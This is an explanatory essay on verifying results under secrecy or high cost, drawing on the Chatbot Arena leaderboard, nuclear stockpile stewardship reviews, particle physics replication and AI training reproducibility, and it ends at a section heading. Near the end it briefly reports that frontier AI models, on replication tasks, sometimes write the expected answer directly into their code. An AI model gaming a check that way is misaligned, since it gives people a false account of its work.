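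Chatbot Arena is less like CMIP because voters ask whatever they like, so two models rarely get the same set of requests. Singh and colleagues also found that on some days a single Google or OpenAI model took part in 34% of the contests, while no model from the small company Reka ever exceeded 3.3%. The operators say they correct the scores for such differences. They have published the code that calculates the scores but only part of the data, and Singh and colleagues had to collect some of theirs by repeatedly visiting the site.

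Climate modellers also make private attempts, adjusting a model many times before they submit it. They have less to gain from this than an AI company, because CMIP names no winner and a centre has to publish long records of temperature, rainfall, wind and sea ice instead of one score. If developers tune a model to match past warming, outsiders may still catch the fault in another variable. A company that publishes only the best of 27 scores gives outsiders much less to examine.

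Singh and colleagues proposed that the leaderboard publish every score, including those of private versions, and limit how many versions a company can test at once. Arena has adopted a weaker remedy. Its policy of 30 April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, still lets companies test several versions, see the results privately and withdraw a version before testing ends. If a company releases one of the versions, that version's score is preliminary until enough new votes come in.

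Publishing everything would be harder for AI than for climate science. Once test questions are public, developers can train on them, deliberately or by accident, and a high score then means little. CASP avoids this by using new protein structures in every round, and a benchmark's organisers could similarly release all the questions and answers after each round. Companies may also object that rivals could train on a full record of their models' answers. The nuclear weapons laboratories had stronger reasons for secrecy but still compared their results with one another privately.

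## How did weapons laboratories justify codes they could neither publish nor fully test?

Three laboratories do most of the scientific work on American nuclear weapons. Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore design the part that explodes, and Sandia designs almost everything else, including the radar and the firing system. The laboratories simulate weapons with some of the most complex programs in existence and keep those programs secret. After the United States stopped nuclear tests in 1992, the laboratories also had no new explosions to compare their simulations with.

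### When explosions settled the question

A modern nuclear weapon has two stages. In the primary, conventional explosives squeeze a plutonium core, called the pit, until it releases a burst of nuclear energy. X-rays from the primary then set off the secondary, where fusion takes place. Nobody can observe the whole process directly, so designers inferred it from theory, experiments and tests of complete devices.

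The United States carried out 1,032 nuclear tests between 1945 and 1992, according to *Peer Review and Design Competition in the NNSA National Security Laboratories* (2015), a report by the National Academies, which advise the US government on science. (The NNSA, or National Nuclear Security Administration, oversees the laboratories.) Designers used the tests to calibrate their codes. The National Academies' *Use of the QMU Methodology*, part of a 2009 evaluation, describes four adjustable parameters, known as knobs, that stand in for processes nobody understands in detail and that together represent the largest gap in scientific knowledge of how a weapon explodes. Designers set the knobs so that the code reproduces important features of past tests.

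As with a tuned climate model, a good match to past data did not show that the physics in the code was right. But designers could use a calibrated code to predict how a new device would behave, then explode the device to check the prediction. Some devices did not perform as expected, including Livermore's first few designs in 1953 and 1954.

The government founded Livermore in 1952 partly to give Los Alamos a rival, and wanted it to pursue different designs. The two laboratories held more than 50 formal design competitions during the Cold War. They also sometimes checked each other's claims. When Livermore was developing an X-ray laser powered by a nuclear bomb, Los Alamos showed that the idea was infeasible. Such reviews were less frequent and less formal than they later became, because a test would show whether a design worked.

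The test archive has limits, however. GAO's *Nuclear Weapons*, a 2006 report by Congress's auditors, points out that only a few of the roughly 1,000 tests were meant to collect data on uncertainties. A successful test showed that a device had worked once, under particular conditions, but not how much the device could change before it failed.

### Stockpile stewardship

President George H. W. Bush signed a nine-month moratorium on testing in 1992, and Bill Clinton extended it. Clinton's government replaced testing with stockpile stewardship, a programme of simulation, smaller experiments and closer inspection of ageing weapons. *The Big Science of Stockpile Stewardship* (Reis, Hanrahan and Levedahl, 2016) is an insiders' account of the programme. Reis led the team that devised it, and his co-authors worked for the NNSA.

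The experiments reproduce parts of an explosion separately. At Los Alamos, an X-ray machine takes pictures of full-scale implosions in which a substitute replaces the weapon's plutonium. At the old test site in Nevada, scientists compress real plutonium in amounts too small to sustain a chain reaction. But codes that each pass their own tests can still give unreliable results when modellers join them together, as the National Research Council's *The Quality of Science and Engineering at the NNSA National Security Laboratories* (2013) warns. (The council was the National Academies' research arm.)

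Experiments answered some questions well. Many experts expected plutonium to deteriorate with age because its radioactive decay produces helium, which might collect in large voids and weaken the metal. The laboratories examined old plutonium from the stockpile and made samples that aged faster by adding a faster-decaying form of plutonium. They found small bubbles but no large voids, and in 2006 they estimated that most plutonium pits in the majority of weapon types would last at least 85 years. Reis and colleagues concede that ten years later scientists still lacked complete data on how aged plutonium behaves when explosives compress it.

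Simulating a whole weapon is harder because the weapons increasingly differ from the versions that designers tested, as parts age and engineers replace materials and add safety features. The National Research Council saw no guarantee that adjustable parameters set using the original devices would still apply, so the laboratories have tried to replace those parameters with better physics. In 2013, code developers acknowledged to National Academies reviewers that they could not yet robustly predict several key phenomena without calibrating the code to each problem.

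Better physics does not always improve a simulation straight away. The reviewers learned that, in one case, switching to a more modern equation of state, which describes how a material responds to pressure and temperature, had made a code's results less accurate. Staff then re-examined the new equation against recent measurements and expected to improve the code. Another analysis found that a simulated implosion depended more on the choice of physical model and numerical method than on the parameter values within a model. Earlier work on uncertainty had concentrated on the parameters.

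The codes had been used for decades but were poorly documented. A typical large Livermore code had up to a million lines, plus about three million in shared libraries. Neither design laboratory had systematically documented the physics, algorithms and software design, so they relied on the developers to remember them. Meanwhile, Livermore's teams had shrunk from about 25 full-time staff per code to about 17. Newman would call this technical debt. It also makes a code's good track record weaker evidence for trusting it, because nobody remembers which choices that record depended on once the developers' knowledge is lost.

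### The margin and the uncertainty

In 2001 the laboratories began using a method called quantification of margins and uncertainties, in which they divide the explosion into stages and assess whether each one will deliver enough for the next to work. The primary, for example, has to release enough energy to set off the secondary.

The margin, M, is the best estimate of what a stage will deliver at the low end of its operating range, minus the best estimate of what the next stage needs. The uncertainty, U, is the sum of two possible errors: how far the amount delivered might fall below its estimate, and how far the amount needed might exceed its estimate. The laboratories then calculate

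confidence ratio = M / U

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a primary should deliver at least 100 units of energy and the secondary needs 70, so M is 30. If the primary might deliver 8 units less than expected and the secondary might need 7 more, U is 15 and the ratio M/U is 2. In the worst credible case, the primary still delivers 92 units and the secondary needs 77. Now suppose that, as the weapon ages, the expected output falls to 88 and U rises to 18. M is also 18, so the ratio is 1 and the margin only just covers the uncertainty. The laboratories can track the ratio over time to decide when to replace a part.

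U is hard to estimate because codes leave out some physical processes and treat others crudely, and in 2009 even the fastest computers could not run the best models in enough detail. The laboratories mostly estimated uncertainty by varying a code's inputs and seeing how much the output changed. The National Academies noted that this method assumes an imperfect code is good at calculating such effects. The generality problem also arose here, because no one had a rule for deciding whether a new problem was similar enough to past tests for the code to be equally accurate. Experienced designers had to judge that.

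The laboratories defined U differently. According to the National Academies' *Comparison and Contrast of the Use of QMU*, Livermore used one standard deviation in its 2007 assessments and Los Alamos used two. If the 15 units in the invented example were one standard deviation, Livermore would report a ratio of 2 and Los Alamos a ratio of 1 for the same weapon. The committee asked for common definitions and warned that applying the method blindly could hide other ways for a weapon to fail, since a change that increases the margin for yield might make the weapon less safe.

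A single ratio also hides the difference between two kinds of uncertainty. Suppose loose manufacturing means that only 90% of a set of weapons will work. With two weapons, the chance that at least one works is 99%. But suppose the weapons are practically identical, and designers are 90% confident of a physical property that every weapon depends on. Either all the weapons work or none do, so using two leaves the chance at 90%. Adding climate models likewise does not help if they all share an error.

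JASON, a group of independent scientists who advise the government, reviewed the method at the NNSA's request in 2004. Both JASON and the National Academies' committee had to consider a method whose conclusions nobody could check with a nuclear test.

Sandia can test many of its non-nuclear parts directly, but it still depends on judgement. In the talk *Believable Fake*, Hutchinson (2016), a senior manager at Sandia, advises engineers to use simulation alongside physical tests and expert opinion, never alone. In one example, engineers simulated a punch breaking through metal. Their software checks covered 94% of the code features that the simulation used, but only 59% of the pairs of features. Hutchinson concluded that there was "irreducible subjectivity" in deciding whether a model was good enough.

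### Rivals with access to the secrets

Because so much depends on judgement, the laboratories built a large system for criticising it. In 2015 the National Academies reported that each laboratory took part in about 800 weapons-related reviews a year. About half were internal, and the rest included people from another weapons laboratory or from outside the weapons complex, such as academics, military customers and British weapons scientists.

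Reviews between Los Alamos and Livermore matter most for the explosion codes because the two laboratories use different programs and different models of plutonium, so agreement between their results is more informative. If the results differ, the teams try to find out why.

The most thorough early exercise was the dual revalidation of the W76, a warhead for submarine-launched missiles. In 1996 and 1997, two teams separately examined the weapon's design, test history and condition. Each team combined staff from one of the two design laboratories with specialists from Sandia. The teams were not wholly independent, because their Sandia component specialists came mainly from the same site in Albuquerque. The laboratories later replaced dual revalidation with smaller reviews that they considered less cumbersome.

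One replacement is the Independent Nuclear Weapons Assessment Process, which began in 2008. The director responsible for a weapon chooses issues for the other design laboratory to examine. A team there simulates the weapon with its own models and codes and reports directly to that director, who also hears the response of the weapon's designers. Since 2003, the law has also required red teams, with members from all three laboratories, to challenge the designers' assumptions.

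These reviews contribute to a letter that each laboratory director writes every year. The letter must state whether the weapons are safe and reliable and whether the country needs to resume testing. In *The architect of stockpile stewardship* (Spivey, 2020), Reis recalls how this practice began. He had suggested that General John Shalikashvili, then the country's most senior military officer, look the directors in the eye and ask whether they could maintain the weapons without testing. Shalikashvili did, and said that somebody should ask again every year.

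The letters partly meet Koskinen's demand for someone who can answer for a model. A director cannot follow the billions of steps in a simulation but can answer for the experiments, the reviews and the decision to accept their results. In the cross-laboratory process, however, the director whose weapon is under review also chooses the questions and receives the answers, which is an obvious weakness. Current and former directors say the process works well because neither laboratory wins or loses, which makes it easier for the teams to speak frankly.

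### What the reviews caught

The two design laboratories had long disagreed about plutonium's equation of state, which they had worked out by fundamentally different methods. When they compared how well each method fitted the data, they resolved some of the differences and reduced the uncertainty in their simulations. In another case, someone who knew about nuclear fuel but had never worked on weapons suggested a better way to study plutonium ageing, and both laboratories adopted it.

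The clearest example of an error that insiders missed comes from Sandia, where staff made a mathematical mistake concerning a safety signal in a system that arms and fires a weapon. Several internal reviewers overlooked it. A reviewer from Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment, who had not worked on weapons systems, found the mistake, and the US Air Force made changes to reduce the problem. This is good evidence for bringing in outsiders, but it is little evidence about the accuracy of the explosion codes, which were not involved.

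Finding a fault did not always lead to a fix. In one case, internal reviewers found that a part was deteriorating, but their evidence was not strong enough to persuade the production team to pay for a full solution. The Air Force and Navy also declined some recommendations, perhaps because of cost or other priorities.

The National Academies judged the review system healthy overall, although they found few cases where it had led to a major change of course. They suggested that the teams were usually right to begin with, and that designers often found their own mistakes while preparing for a review. The committee also looked for problems that reviewers had missed and found no clear examples. This last finding is weak evidence, because nuclear tests, which could expose a mistake that every reviewer had missed, ended in 1992, and such a mistake might now remain hidden for decades.

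### A bad competition and the danger of agreement

The Reliable Replacement Warhead competition shows how rivalry can go wrong. In 2005 Congress told the NNSA to investigate a new warhead that would not need nuclear testing, and the NNSA had Los Alamos and Livermore compete to design it. Each team criticised the other's design at a large meeting attended by officials from the NNSA and the Department of Defense. The criticism improved both designs, but the teams could not discuss and answer it among themselves before presenting to the people who would choose the winner. The National Academies found that the resulting resentment between the laboratories, and their mistrust of the NNSA, persisted in 2015.

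Congress cancelled the project before anyone built a prototype, so the designers never learned whether the winning design was practical. The committee recommended that rival experts review each other's work, and have time to answer criticism, before their results go to potential customers.

Some observers also worry that the laboratories are becoming less independent of each other, because more staff now move between them and the government has encouraged them to share codes and methods. The National Academies urged Los Alamos and Livermore to keep separate design teams that use different approaches.

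It is hard to keep two laboratories' codes independent without giving up some of the benefits of review. If one laboratory has a better model of plutonium, the other should learn from it, but once both use the same model, their agreement no longer provides a separate check on it. The laboratories can reasonably share measurements, definitions and known corrections while writing their own codes and choosing their own approximations. Maintaining two codes costs more than maintaining one, but comparing them can reveal some errors.

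### An open test of related codes

The National Ignition Facility at Livermore gave outsiders an unusual chance to see how well codes of this kind predict something new. Its lasers heat a small metal cylinder, which fills with X-rays that crush a capsule of deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen, until the atoms fuse. The experiment counts as ignition if fusion releases more energy than the lasers delivered. The laboratories have used some of their large weapons codes to design such capsules and can publish much of the work.

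The codes predicted that the designs would ignite, or at least that fusion would heat the fuel substantially. Neither happened in the first campaign. *External Review of the National Ignition Campaign* (Crandall, 2012) summarises the views of outside experts who met that May. The experiments had reached only a tenth of the target on the facility's main measure of progress. Modellers had needed to adjust the X-ray energy in their simulations by up to 60% to match the capsule's observed motion, although a better equation of state had recently reduced the correction to about 20%. The reviewers were most concerned that the codes had become a poor guide for choosing the next experiment.

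The review panel included a scientist from Los Alamos, one from the British weapons establishment and several from universities. None of its members thought ignition likely by the end of 2012. Physics Today's *NIF to shift emphasis after the facility's failure to achieve ignition* (2012) reported that the campaign ended on 30 September without it.

*Detailed Implosion Modeling of DT-Layered Experiments on the National Ignition Facility* (Clark, Hinkel and colleagues, 2012) describes in detail the gap between Livermore's simulations and its experiments. Livermore scientists adjusted the X-rays in their simulations until the simulated capsules imploded at the right time and speed. The simulations then matched most other measurements, but the real capsules usually produced only a fifth to a tenth as much fusion as the simulated ones. A code can therefore reproduce many measurements and still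 be badly wrong about the one its users care about most, which here was the fusion yield.

The scientists had also used simulations to decide which details mattered. These suggested that the thin plastic film holding the capsule in place had only a very minor effect on the implosion's final shape. Reis and colleagues describe later X-ray images that showed defects where the film touched the capsule. A film 110 nanometres thick, hundreds of times thinner than a human hair, could substantially disturb the implosion. By 2015, simulations that included newly identified effects had significantly narrowed the gap between simulations and experiments, according to *New NIF Implosion Models Reduce Discrepancies* (Osolin, 2015).

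On 5 December 2022 the National Ignition Facility achieved ignition, using 2.1 megajoules of laser energy to release 3.15 megajoules of fusion energy from the capsule. A week earlier, a method combining simulations, machine learning and data from previous shots had put the chance of success at about 50%, much higher than for any earlier design, according to Imperial College London's *Predicting fusion ignition*. The Livermore team (Spears, Brandon and colleagues) published the method in 2025 in *Predicting fusion ignition at the National Ignition Facility with physics-informed deep learning*. Gizmodo's *Scientists Taught AI to Predict Nuclear Fusion Success* gives the paper's estimate as 74%.

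One success cannot show whether 50% or 74% was the right figure. More impressively, Livermore has repeated ignition several times, and a Los Alamos-led team also achieved it at the facility with a modified target, as Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced. But these successes followed a decade of experiments that had shown scientists where their simulations were wrong.

The National Ignition Facility's early failure does not prove that the weapons codes are equally wrong about the stockpile. Designers had calibrated those codes against nuclear tests of similar weapons, whereas nobody had ever ignited a laser-driven capsule. The failure is more relevant to weapons that have aged or changed, because the codes then have to predict behavior further from the test data. Scientists discovered the gap between prediction and result at the facility by running the experiment, but under the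 moratorium they cannot do the same with a whole weapon.

### Critics inside and outside

Some of the best criticism of the laboratories came from Ray Kidder, a veteran Livermore weapons designer. In the 1980s, members of Congress asked Livermore to let Kidder study whether the country needed tests to keep its weapons reliable. Livermore's management argued that tests were needed, but Kidder concluded that experienced designers could keep the weapons reliable by judging their condition and building new copies as old ones wore out.

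The anthropologist Hugh Gusterson, who began studying Livermore's scientists in 1987, describes what happened next in *How Do You Know a Nuclear Weapon Works If You Can't Test It?* (Institute for Advanced Study, 2015). In May 1993 Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary invited the laboratory directors to explain why they needed more tests. She also invited Kidder and two other physicists who favoured a ban. On the second day, one director offered to find a way to keep the weapons reliable without tests, provided the laboratories received the same resources as before.

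Gusterson was struck that Livermore reversed its position within a decade and built an internal consensus around the new one. By 2015 its designers were very confident in the weapons, partly because they agreed with one another. But the directors had accepted the new approach before the laboratories had built the machines it depended on, so experimental results cannot explain the initial change. Consensus among people whose budgets depend on the answer is weak evidence unless they can point to tests that might have proved them wrong.

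Kidder and the physicist Richard Garwin also criticised the programme that replaced testing. They wanted to replace old weapons with exact copies of tested designs, so that the test archive would remain directly relevant. The laboratories instead allow changes during refurbishment and use experiments, simulation and judgement to show that the changes are safe. The critics are right that copying would reduce dependence on the codes, but exact copies are not always possible, because some of the old technology is obsolete and the United States had closed the factory that made its plutonium pits.

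Sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued in 1995 that weapons design depends partly on tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing and cannot fully write down, so a country that stopped designing and testing weapons could gradually lose the ability to make them. One retired designer told Gusterson that an inexperienced designer with a code was like a drunk driver who wrongly believes he has excellent judgement. In 2015 the National Academies expected that in about a decade the design laboratories would have no staff left with hands-on experience of weapons design and testing.

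In 1999, when the Senate was considering a treaty to ban nuclear tests, former senior officials Brent Scowcroft, Henry Kissinger and John Deutch wrote that nobody had yet made the scientific case for maintaining the weapons indefinitely without testing. The Senate did not approve the treaty. Reis and colleagues reply that the programme later overcame such doubts, and that the government certified the weapons every year. The plutonium experiments support their case better than the annual certificates do, because the certificates rest on the methods the critics questioned.

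In October 2025 President Donald Trump announced he had ordered the government to start testing nuclear weapons on an equal basis with other countries. A few days later, Energy Secretary Chris Wright said the tests planned at that time would not involve nuclear explosions. The moratorium on explosive tests therefore still held as of November 2025, although the president had put its future in doubt.

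### What secrecy left in place and what it removed

Despite classification, the laboratories kept several things that help people find errors:

- Competent rivals. Los Alamos and Livermore can see each other's secrets and have the expertise and computers to repeat each other's work with different codes.
- Cleared outsiders. British scientists, JASON and the National Academies' committees have all examined classified work. Officials can also widen this circle quickly if they want to. O'Leary's department arranged a security clearance in one day so that Frank von Hippel, a Princeton physicist who supported a test ban, could attend the 1993 meeting.
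- Past test data. Reviewers can check whether a code reproduces the results of real explosions, even if those explosions do not cover every change in the weapons.
- A public owner. Congress required the red teams, funded the cross-laboratory reviews, ordered an evaluation of the margin-to-uncertainty method and cancelled the replacement warhead. It could also ask for a dissenter's opinion, as it did with Kidder.

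The laboratories also shared some codes with outside users. Los Alamos's MCNP, which simulates how radiation moves through matter, has more than 10,000 users around the world, and their experience helps expose faults in it.

Secrecy rules out criticism by anyone the government has not cleared. Outside scientists cannot repeat a simulation of a complete weapon, look for errors in its code or publish a rival analysis of the same data. Officials therefore decide, directly or indirectly, who may criticize the work. The laboratories may have good venues for criticism by Longino's conditions, but the public can seldom see whether anyone acts on it. In 2013, for example, National Academies reviewers reported concerns about a strategic issue in the laboratories' work on how materials flow and mix, but explained them only in a classified annex. Readers without clearance cannot find out what the problem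 was or whether the laboratories fixed it.

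## How can a result be checked when only a few can afford to build the thing?

Cost can limit outside checking almost as much as secrecy does. In particle physics and radio astronomy, only one machine in the world may be able to produce the data, and nobody will pay for a second just to check the first one's results. Scientists in these fields have found other ways to catch mistakes, some of which also work for AI models that are too expensive to train twice.

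They have four main options:

- Build the apparatus again, preferably to a different design. A fault in the first version is then less likely to recur.
- Repeat the measurement with the same apparatus. This exposes flukes, but a fault in the apparatus will usually affect both measurements.
- Reanalyse the existing data. This can expose a mistake in the calculations, but seldom one in the recordings.
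- Test the claim by another route, using evidence of a different kind.

In *Reproducibility and Replication of Experimental Particle Physics Results*, Junk and Lyons (2020) use "reproduce" only for getting a result again from the same data with the same methods and software. They point out that this tests only the computation, because a flawed result will have the same flaws when reproduced.

They also describe a claim that was tested by another route. The LSND experiment detected more electron neutrinos than expected in a beam of mostly muon neutrinos, which are another type. Some physicists suggested that muon neutrinos were turning into an unknown fourth type and then into electron neutrinos. If so, some neutrinos should go missing from other beams too. Other experiments looked for such losses, and their combined data ruled out the values that would explain LSND's result. Physicists could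 test the explanation without rebuilding LSND, but they still don't know what caused its signal.

### The experimenters' regress

Building a second apparatus may do little to check a result if nobody knows what a working one should show. The sociologist Harry Collins argued this in *Changing Order* (1985), using a dispute in physics. Around 1970 the physicist Joseph Weber reported that large aluminium bars were picking up gravitational waves. Other physicists built similar detectors and found nothing, but Weber could reply that theirs were not good enough. Physicists could not tell whether a detector was good without knowing whether there were waves for it to find, and they needed a good detector to know that. Collins called this circle the experimenters' regress. He argued that experiments alone could not break it, and that scientists end such disputes partly by judging one another's competence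 and reputation.

The philosopher Allan Franklin replied in the 1990s that physicists had better reasons than that for rejecting Weber's claim. Critics had fed artificial pulses of known strength into the detectors, and their method of analysis picked up the pulses better than Weber's did. Weber had also reported matching signals from his own detector and one in Rochester, New York, although a confusion over time zones meant that the two recordings were four hours apart.

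Collins objected that calibration assumes the artificial pulse resembles the real signal. That is a fair point about the pulses, but scientists can often find a mistake without knowing the right answer. The time-zone error was one such mistake, because signals recorded four hours apart are not a match whether or not gravitational waves exist.

A similar circle can arise inside one laboratory when researchers decide which data are good by looking at the result. In 1981 a Stanford group reported that 14 of 39 measurements on tiny niobium spheres showed the fractional electric charge of a free quark, which nobody had ever seen. The group could see the charges while choosing which runs to keep. According to Junk and Lyons, the physicist Luis Alvarez suggested that the computer add a secret random number to each charge until the group had finished choosing. The group published no further results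 from the experiment. Particle physicists now often hide results from themselves in this way, a practice called blind analysis.

### Two detectors at one collider

The Large Hadron Collider, near Geneva, accelerates protons around a 27-kilometre ring and smashes them together. Two general-purpose detectors, ATLAS and CMS, record collisions at different points on the ring, and each has a collaboration of more than 3,000 physicists. Symmetry, a particle physics magazine, reports that scientists designed the detectors partly to check each other's conclusions, and that the two collaborations kept their data separate before both announced the Higgs boson in 2012.

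The ATLAS and CMS detectors have quite different designs. Grannis and Montgomery (2023), in *Motivation for Two Detectors at a Particle Physics Collider*, explain that ATLAS measures muons, heavier relatives of the electron, with huge magnets outside the rest of the detector, while CMS is built around a single powerful magnet. CMS tracks particles entirely with silicon sensors, and ATLAS uses both silicon sensors and thin gas-filled tubes. A fault in one technology is therefore unlikely to appear in both detectors.

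Grannis and Montgomery worked on D0, the second detector at the Tevatron, an American collider that closed in 2011. They naturally favour having two detectors, but their examples include mistakes by both teams. In 2011 the other Tevatron detector, CDF, saw signs of an unknown particle. D0 followed the same analysis closely and found nothing. If the particle were real, the chance of that would have been below 1 in 100,000. In 2008 D0 had announced a particle, but CDF and a later experiment contradicted the mass it reported. D0's physicists never found their mistake, but conceded that others should disregard the result.

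A second detector can check a result only if it can make the same measurement. D0 found an unexpected imbalance between two kinds of muon pair, and it could reverse its magnets to control for false signals. CDF, the second detector, could not do this, and in 2023 the result was still unconfirmed.

ATLAS and CMS also have a good deal in common. They record collisions from the same beams and rely on similar theories of what is inside a proton. According to CERN, the laboratory that runs the collider, physicists designed both using GEANT, a program that simulates how particles pass through matter. Agreement between the two experiments cannot rule out a mistake in these shared parts. Physicists have to test those parts separately, as they did when they fired particle beams at sections of the detectors before the collider started.

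### One telescope, several images

The Event Horizon Telescope combines radio telescopes around the world to see as much detail as a single dish the size of the Earth could. It is the only such network for observing black holes, so its scientists can't check their results against a second network and have tried to make their analyses independent instead.

The image depends heavily on the analysis because the telescopes sample only a small part of the information needed to make it. Doboszewski and Elder explain that many very different images fit the data, so astronomers have to add assumptions, such as how smooth the image should be, to arrive at one. A team that expected a ring might choose assumptions that produced a ring.

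In 2018 the Event Horizon Telescope collaboration gave its observations of the black hole in the galaxy M87 to four teams, which worked for seven weeks without seeing one another's images. Two teams used a long-established method and the other two used newer ones. All four teams' images showed a ring. The collaboration then tested its software on simulated data from known shapes, including a disc with no hole, to check that it did not produce rings where there were none.

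The four teams all used data from the same telescopes on the same nights in 2017, so they could have shared an error in the recordings. Outsiders who reanalysed the published data could have shared it too. In 2022 Makoto Miyoshi and colleagues reported finding a bright core and a jet instead of a ring. The collaboration replied that the Miyoshi group's analysis was flawed, and several other outside groups did find a ring.

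A later method called PRIMO produced a much sharper ring from the same data, but it was trained on simulations of black holes, and Doboszewski and Elder warn that it may inherit the biases of those simulations. Its image is therefore weaker evidence for the ring than the four teams' images, even though it looks more convincing. The collaboration's newer images are a better check because they use observations from 2018 and 2021, so they don't depend on anything peculiar to the 2017 data.

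### The W boson

Checks on the mass of the W boson, a particle that carries the weak nuclear force, disagreed. The Standard Model, the main theory of particle physics, currently predicts a mass of 80,357 ± 6 MeV (the unit physicists use for particle masses), based on other measured quantities. In 2022 CDF published the most precise measurement yet, 80,433.5 ± 9.4 MeV, which, if correct, meant the theory was incomplete.

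The CMS Collaboration (2024), in *High-precision measurement of the W boson mass with the CMS experiment*, reported 80,360.2 ± 9.9 MeV, close to the prediction. If the errors in the two measurements are unrelated, the uncertainty in the difference between them is

√(9.4² + 9.9²) ≈ 13.7 MeV

The measurements differ by 73.3 MeV, more than five times that uncertainty, so chance is a very unlikely explanation.

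Amoroso, Andari and colleagues (2023), in *Compatibility and combination of world W-boson mass measurements*, had already compared the earlier results using common theoretical assumptions. The probability that all of them were compatible was 0.5%, but it rose to 91% without CDF's result. Grünewald, Gurtu and Kretzschmar (2026), in *Mass and Width of the W Boson*, report that after the group added new results from CMS and ATLAS in May 2026, the probability was 0.06% with CDF's result and 96.9% without it. Their world average, 80,362.5 ± 7.7 MeV, excludes CDF's result.

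This may look like the circle that Collins described, because physicists set aside a measurement that disagreed with the others, though they had found no mistake in it. Grannis and Montgomery had raised the possibility that the earlier measurements had followed one another and that CDF's was right. To keep its physicists from steering towards the expected answer, CMS had its software add a secret offset of up to 500 MeV in either direction to the measured mass until they had fixed their procedures. They also tested their method on the Z boson, whose mass is known very precisely. A Z can decay into two muons, and a W into one muon and a neutrino that the detector cannot register. The physicists ignored one of the Z's muons, as if it were a neutrino, and still got the right mass.

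CDF had hidden its result during analysis too, so blinding does not catch every kind of error. The CMS measurement is also open to criticism. *Status of the W boson mass* (2025) points out that CMS used only muons and only one of their properties, which limits how well CMS can check its own result.

CDF and D0 used the same collider and simulation codes, but only CDF's result disagrees with the other measurements. An error in the codes could have affected both experiments, but it is hard to see why it would have affected only CDF. *Status of the W boson mass* argues more generally that the theory of how W bosons are produced is unlikely to explain the disagreement. It adds that CDF's full result also does not fit well with CDF's own earlier measurement, which used part of the same data.

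The Tevatron has closed, so physicists can only reanalyze the measurement made there, not repeat it. *Modeling Uncertainties on the Z Boson Background* (2025) examines one possible error in how CDF accounted for Z bosons that look like W bosons. This error could have raised CDF's result by up to 8 MeV in the muon data, which is more than CDF had allowed for but far too little to explain the gap. The paper recommends releasing CDF's simulated data so that outsiders can look further.

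*New W boson mass measurement agrees with Standard Model predictions* (Dumé, 2026) describes the CMS result as refuting CDF's. Physicists have good reason to think CDF's value is wrong, but until somebody finds the mistake, they will not know whether other experiments could make the same one.

### Training the same model twice

AI companies rarely publish what it costs to train their best models. In 2024 Ben Cottier and colleagues at Epoch AI, a research group, estimated that the hardware and energy for training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, cost about $40 million. They found that the cost of the most expensive training runs had multiplied by about 2.4 each year since 2016. At that rate, training a leading model in 2026 would cost about $550 million, not counting salaries and failed experiments.

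Even someone with the money and the full recipe would not end up with the same weights. Training starts from random numbers and usually presents the examples in a random order. Developers can fix both by using the same seed, the number from which a program generates its random numbers. But large training runs split the arithmetic among thousands of chips, and the order in which the chips add up their results can vary. Because computers round numbers, that order can change the total. For example, if a computer kept only four digits, adding 0.4 to 1,000 twice would leave 1,000, but adding 0.4 and 0.4 first would give 1,001. Over billions of steps, these tiny differences can lead two runs to different weights. Junk and Lyons describe the same problem in particle physics, where a very small difference can change a program's output completely if it pushes a number over a threshold.

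Retraining a model with a different seed can change its behavior as well as its weights, as Tom McCoy, Junghyun Min and Tal Linzen showed in a 2020 paper. They took BERT, a language model from Google, and trained it 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another, changing only the seed. All 100 versions scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the standard test. The researchers then tried sentences with the subject and object swapped. "The doctor visited the lawyer", for instance, does not imply that the lawyer visited the doctor. Accuracy on these sentences ranged from 0% to 66%.

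In reinforcement learning, where a program improves by trial and error, changing the seed can also affect whether a result replicates, according to evidence cited in *Enabling End-To-End Machine Learning Replicability* (2018). In 2025 Oskar van der Wal and colleagues published PolyPythias, a set of 45 new training runs covering five sizes of language model and nine seeds. Most runs of the same size developed similarly, but in a few, training went badly wrong. The largest of these models had 410 million weights, far fewer than a frontier model has, and nobody has published a comparable experiment at the frontier.

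Rebuilding an AI model is a different kind of check from building a second detector. The ATLAS and CMS detectors measure the same Higgs boson, but a second training run produces a new model. The second run can show what a training recipe tends to produce, but it may not reproduce the rare faults of the particular model people use.

### Rebuilding and reviewing DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek's R1 has had more outside checking of this kind than most leading models. In January 2025 the company released the model's weights and a description of the method, but not the training data or the full training code. DeepSeek had started from an earlier model, V3, and given it problems in subjects such as mathematics, rewarding it when the final answer was right. The company reported that the model learned to reason at length and correct itself.

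Within days, Jiayi Pan and colleagues at Berkeley used the method to train a small model on a number puzzle for less than $30, and saw similar behaviour. Zichen Liu and colleagues later found that V3 sometimes corrected itself even before this training, and that a flaw in DeepSeek's training formula encouraged long wrong answers. These small experiments supported the claim that the method works but cast doubt on part of DeepSeek's explanation of why.

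Hugging Face, which runs a website for sharing models, set out to rebuild the missing data and code in a project called Open R1. By May 2025 it had a small model that roughly matched one of the small models DeepSeek had released alongside R1. But Hugging Face had trained its model on text generated by R1, so the project confirmed that a small model can learn from R1's output, but not that DeepSeek had trained R1 the way it described.

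Nature published a paper on DeepSeek's R1 in September 2025 after eight experts had reviewed it. R1 was probably the first major language model to go through peer review. In response to the reviewers, DeepSeek toned down language that made the model sound human and added details about its training data and safety. DeepSeek also estimated in the paper that the additional training that turned V3 into R1 cost $294,000, based on 147,000 hours of chip time at an assumed $2 an hour. It had earlier estimated the cost of V3's final training run at about $5.6 million on the same basis, excluding the research that led up to it.

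Some people suspected that DeepSeek had trained R1 on answers from OpenAI's models. The company told the reviewers that it had not copied OpenAI's reasoning examples, though V3's training text came from the web and probably included some AI-written material. The reviewers had no way to confirm this. One of them, Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, told Nature that he could not be completely sure, but that other groups' attempts to replicate the method suggested it was good enough without OpenAI's examples. Those attempts make DeepSeek's account plausible, but checking what the company actually did would require its records.

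AI may make small-scale checks much cheaper. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026) describes an AI agent, Faraday, trained on 310 tasks from 100 papers. Each task removes a figure showing a paper's results, and the agent has to run experiments to recreate it. Faraday is better than frontier models at shrinking an experiment without changing what it tests, and less likely to write the expected answer directly into its code. Cheap agents could check many more published methods, but they cannot show that a result from a small model holds in a model thousands of times larger.

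### Two competitors test each other's models

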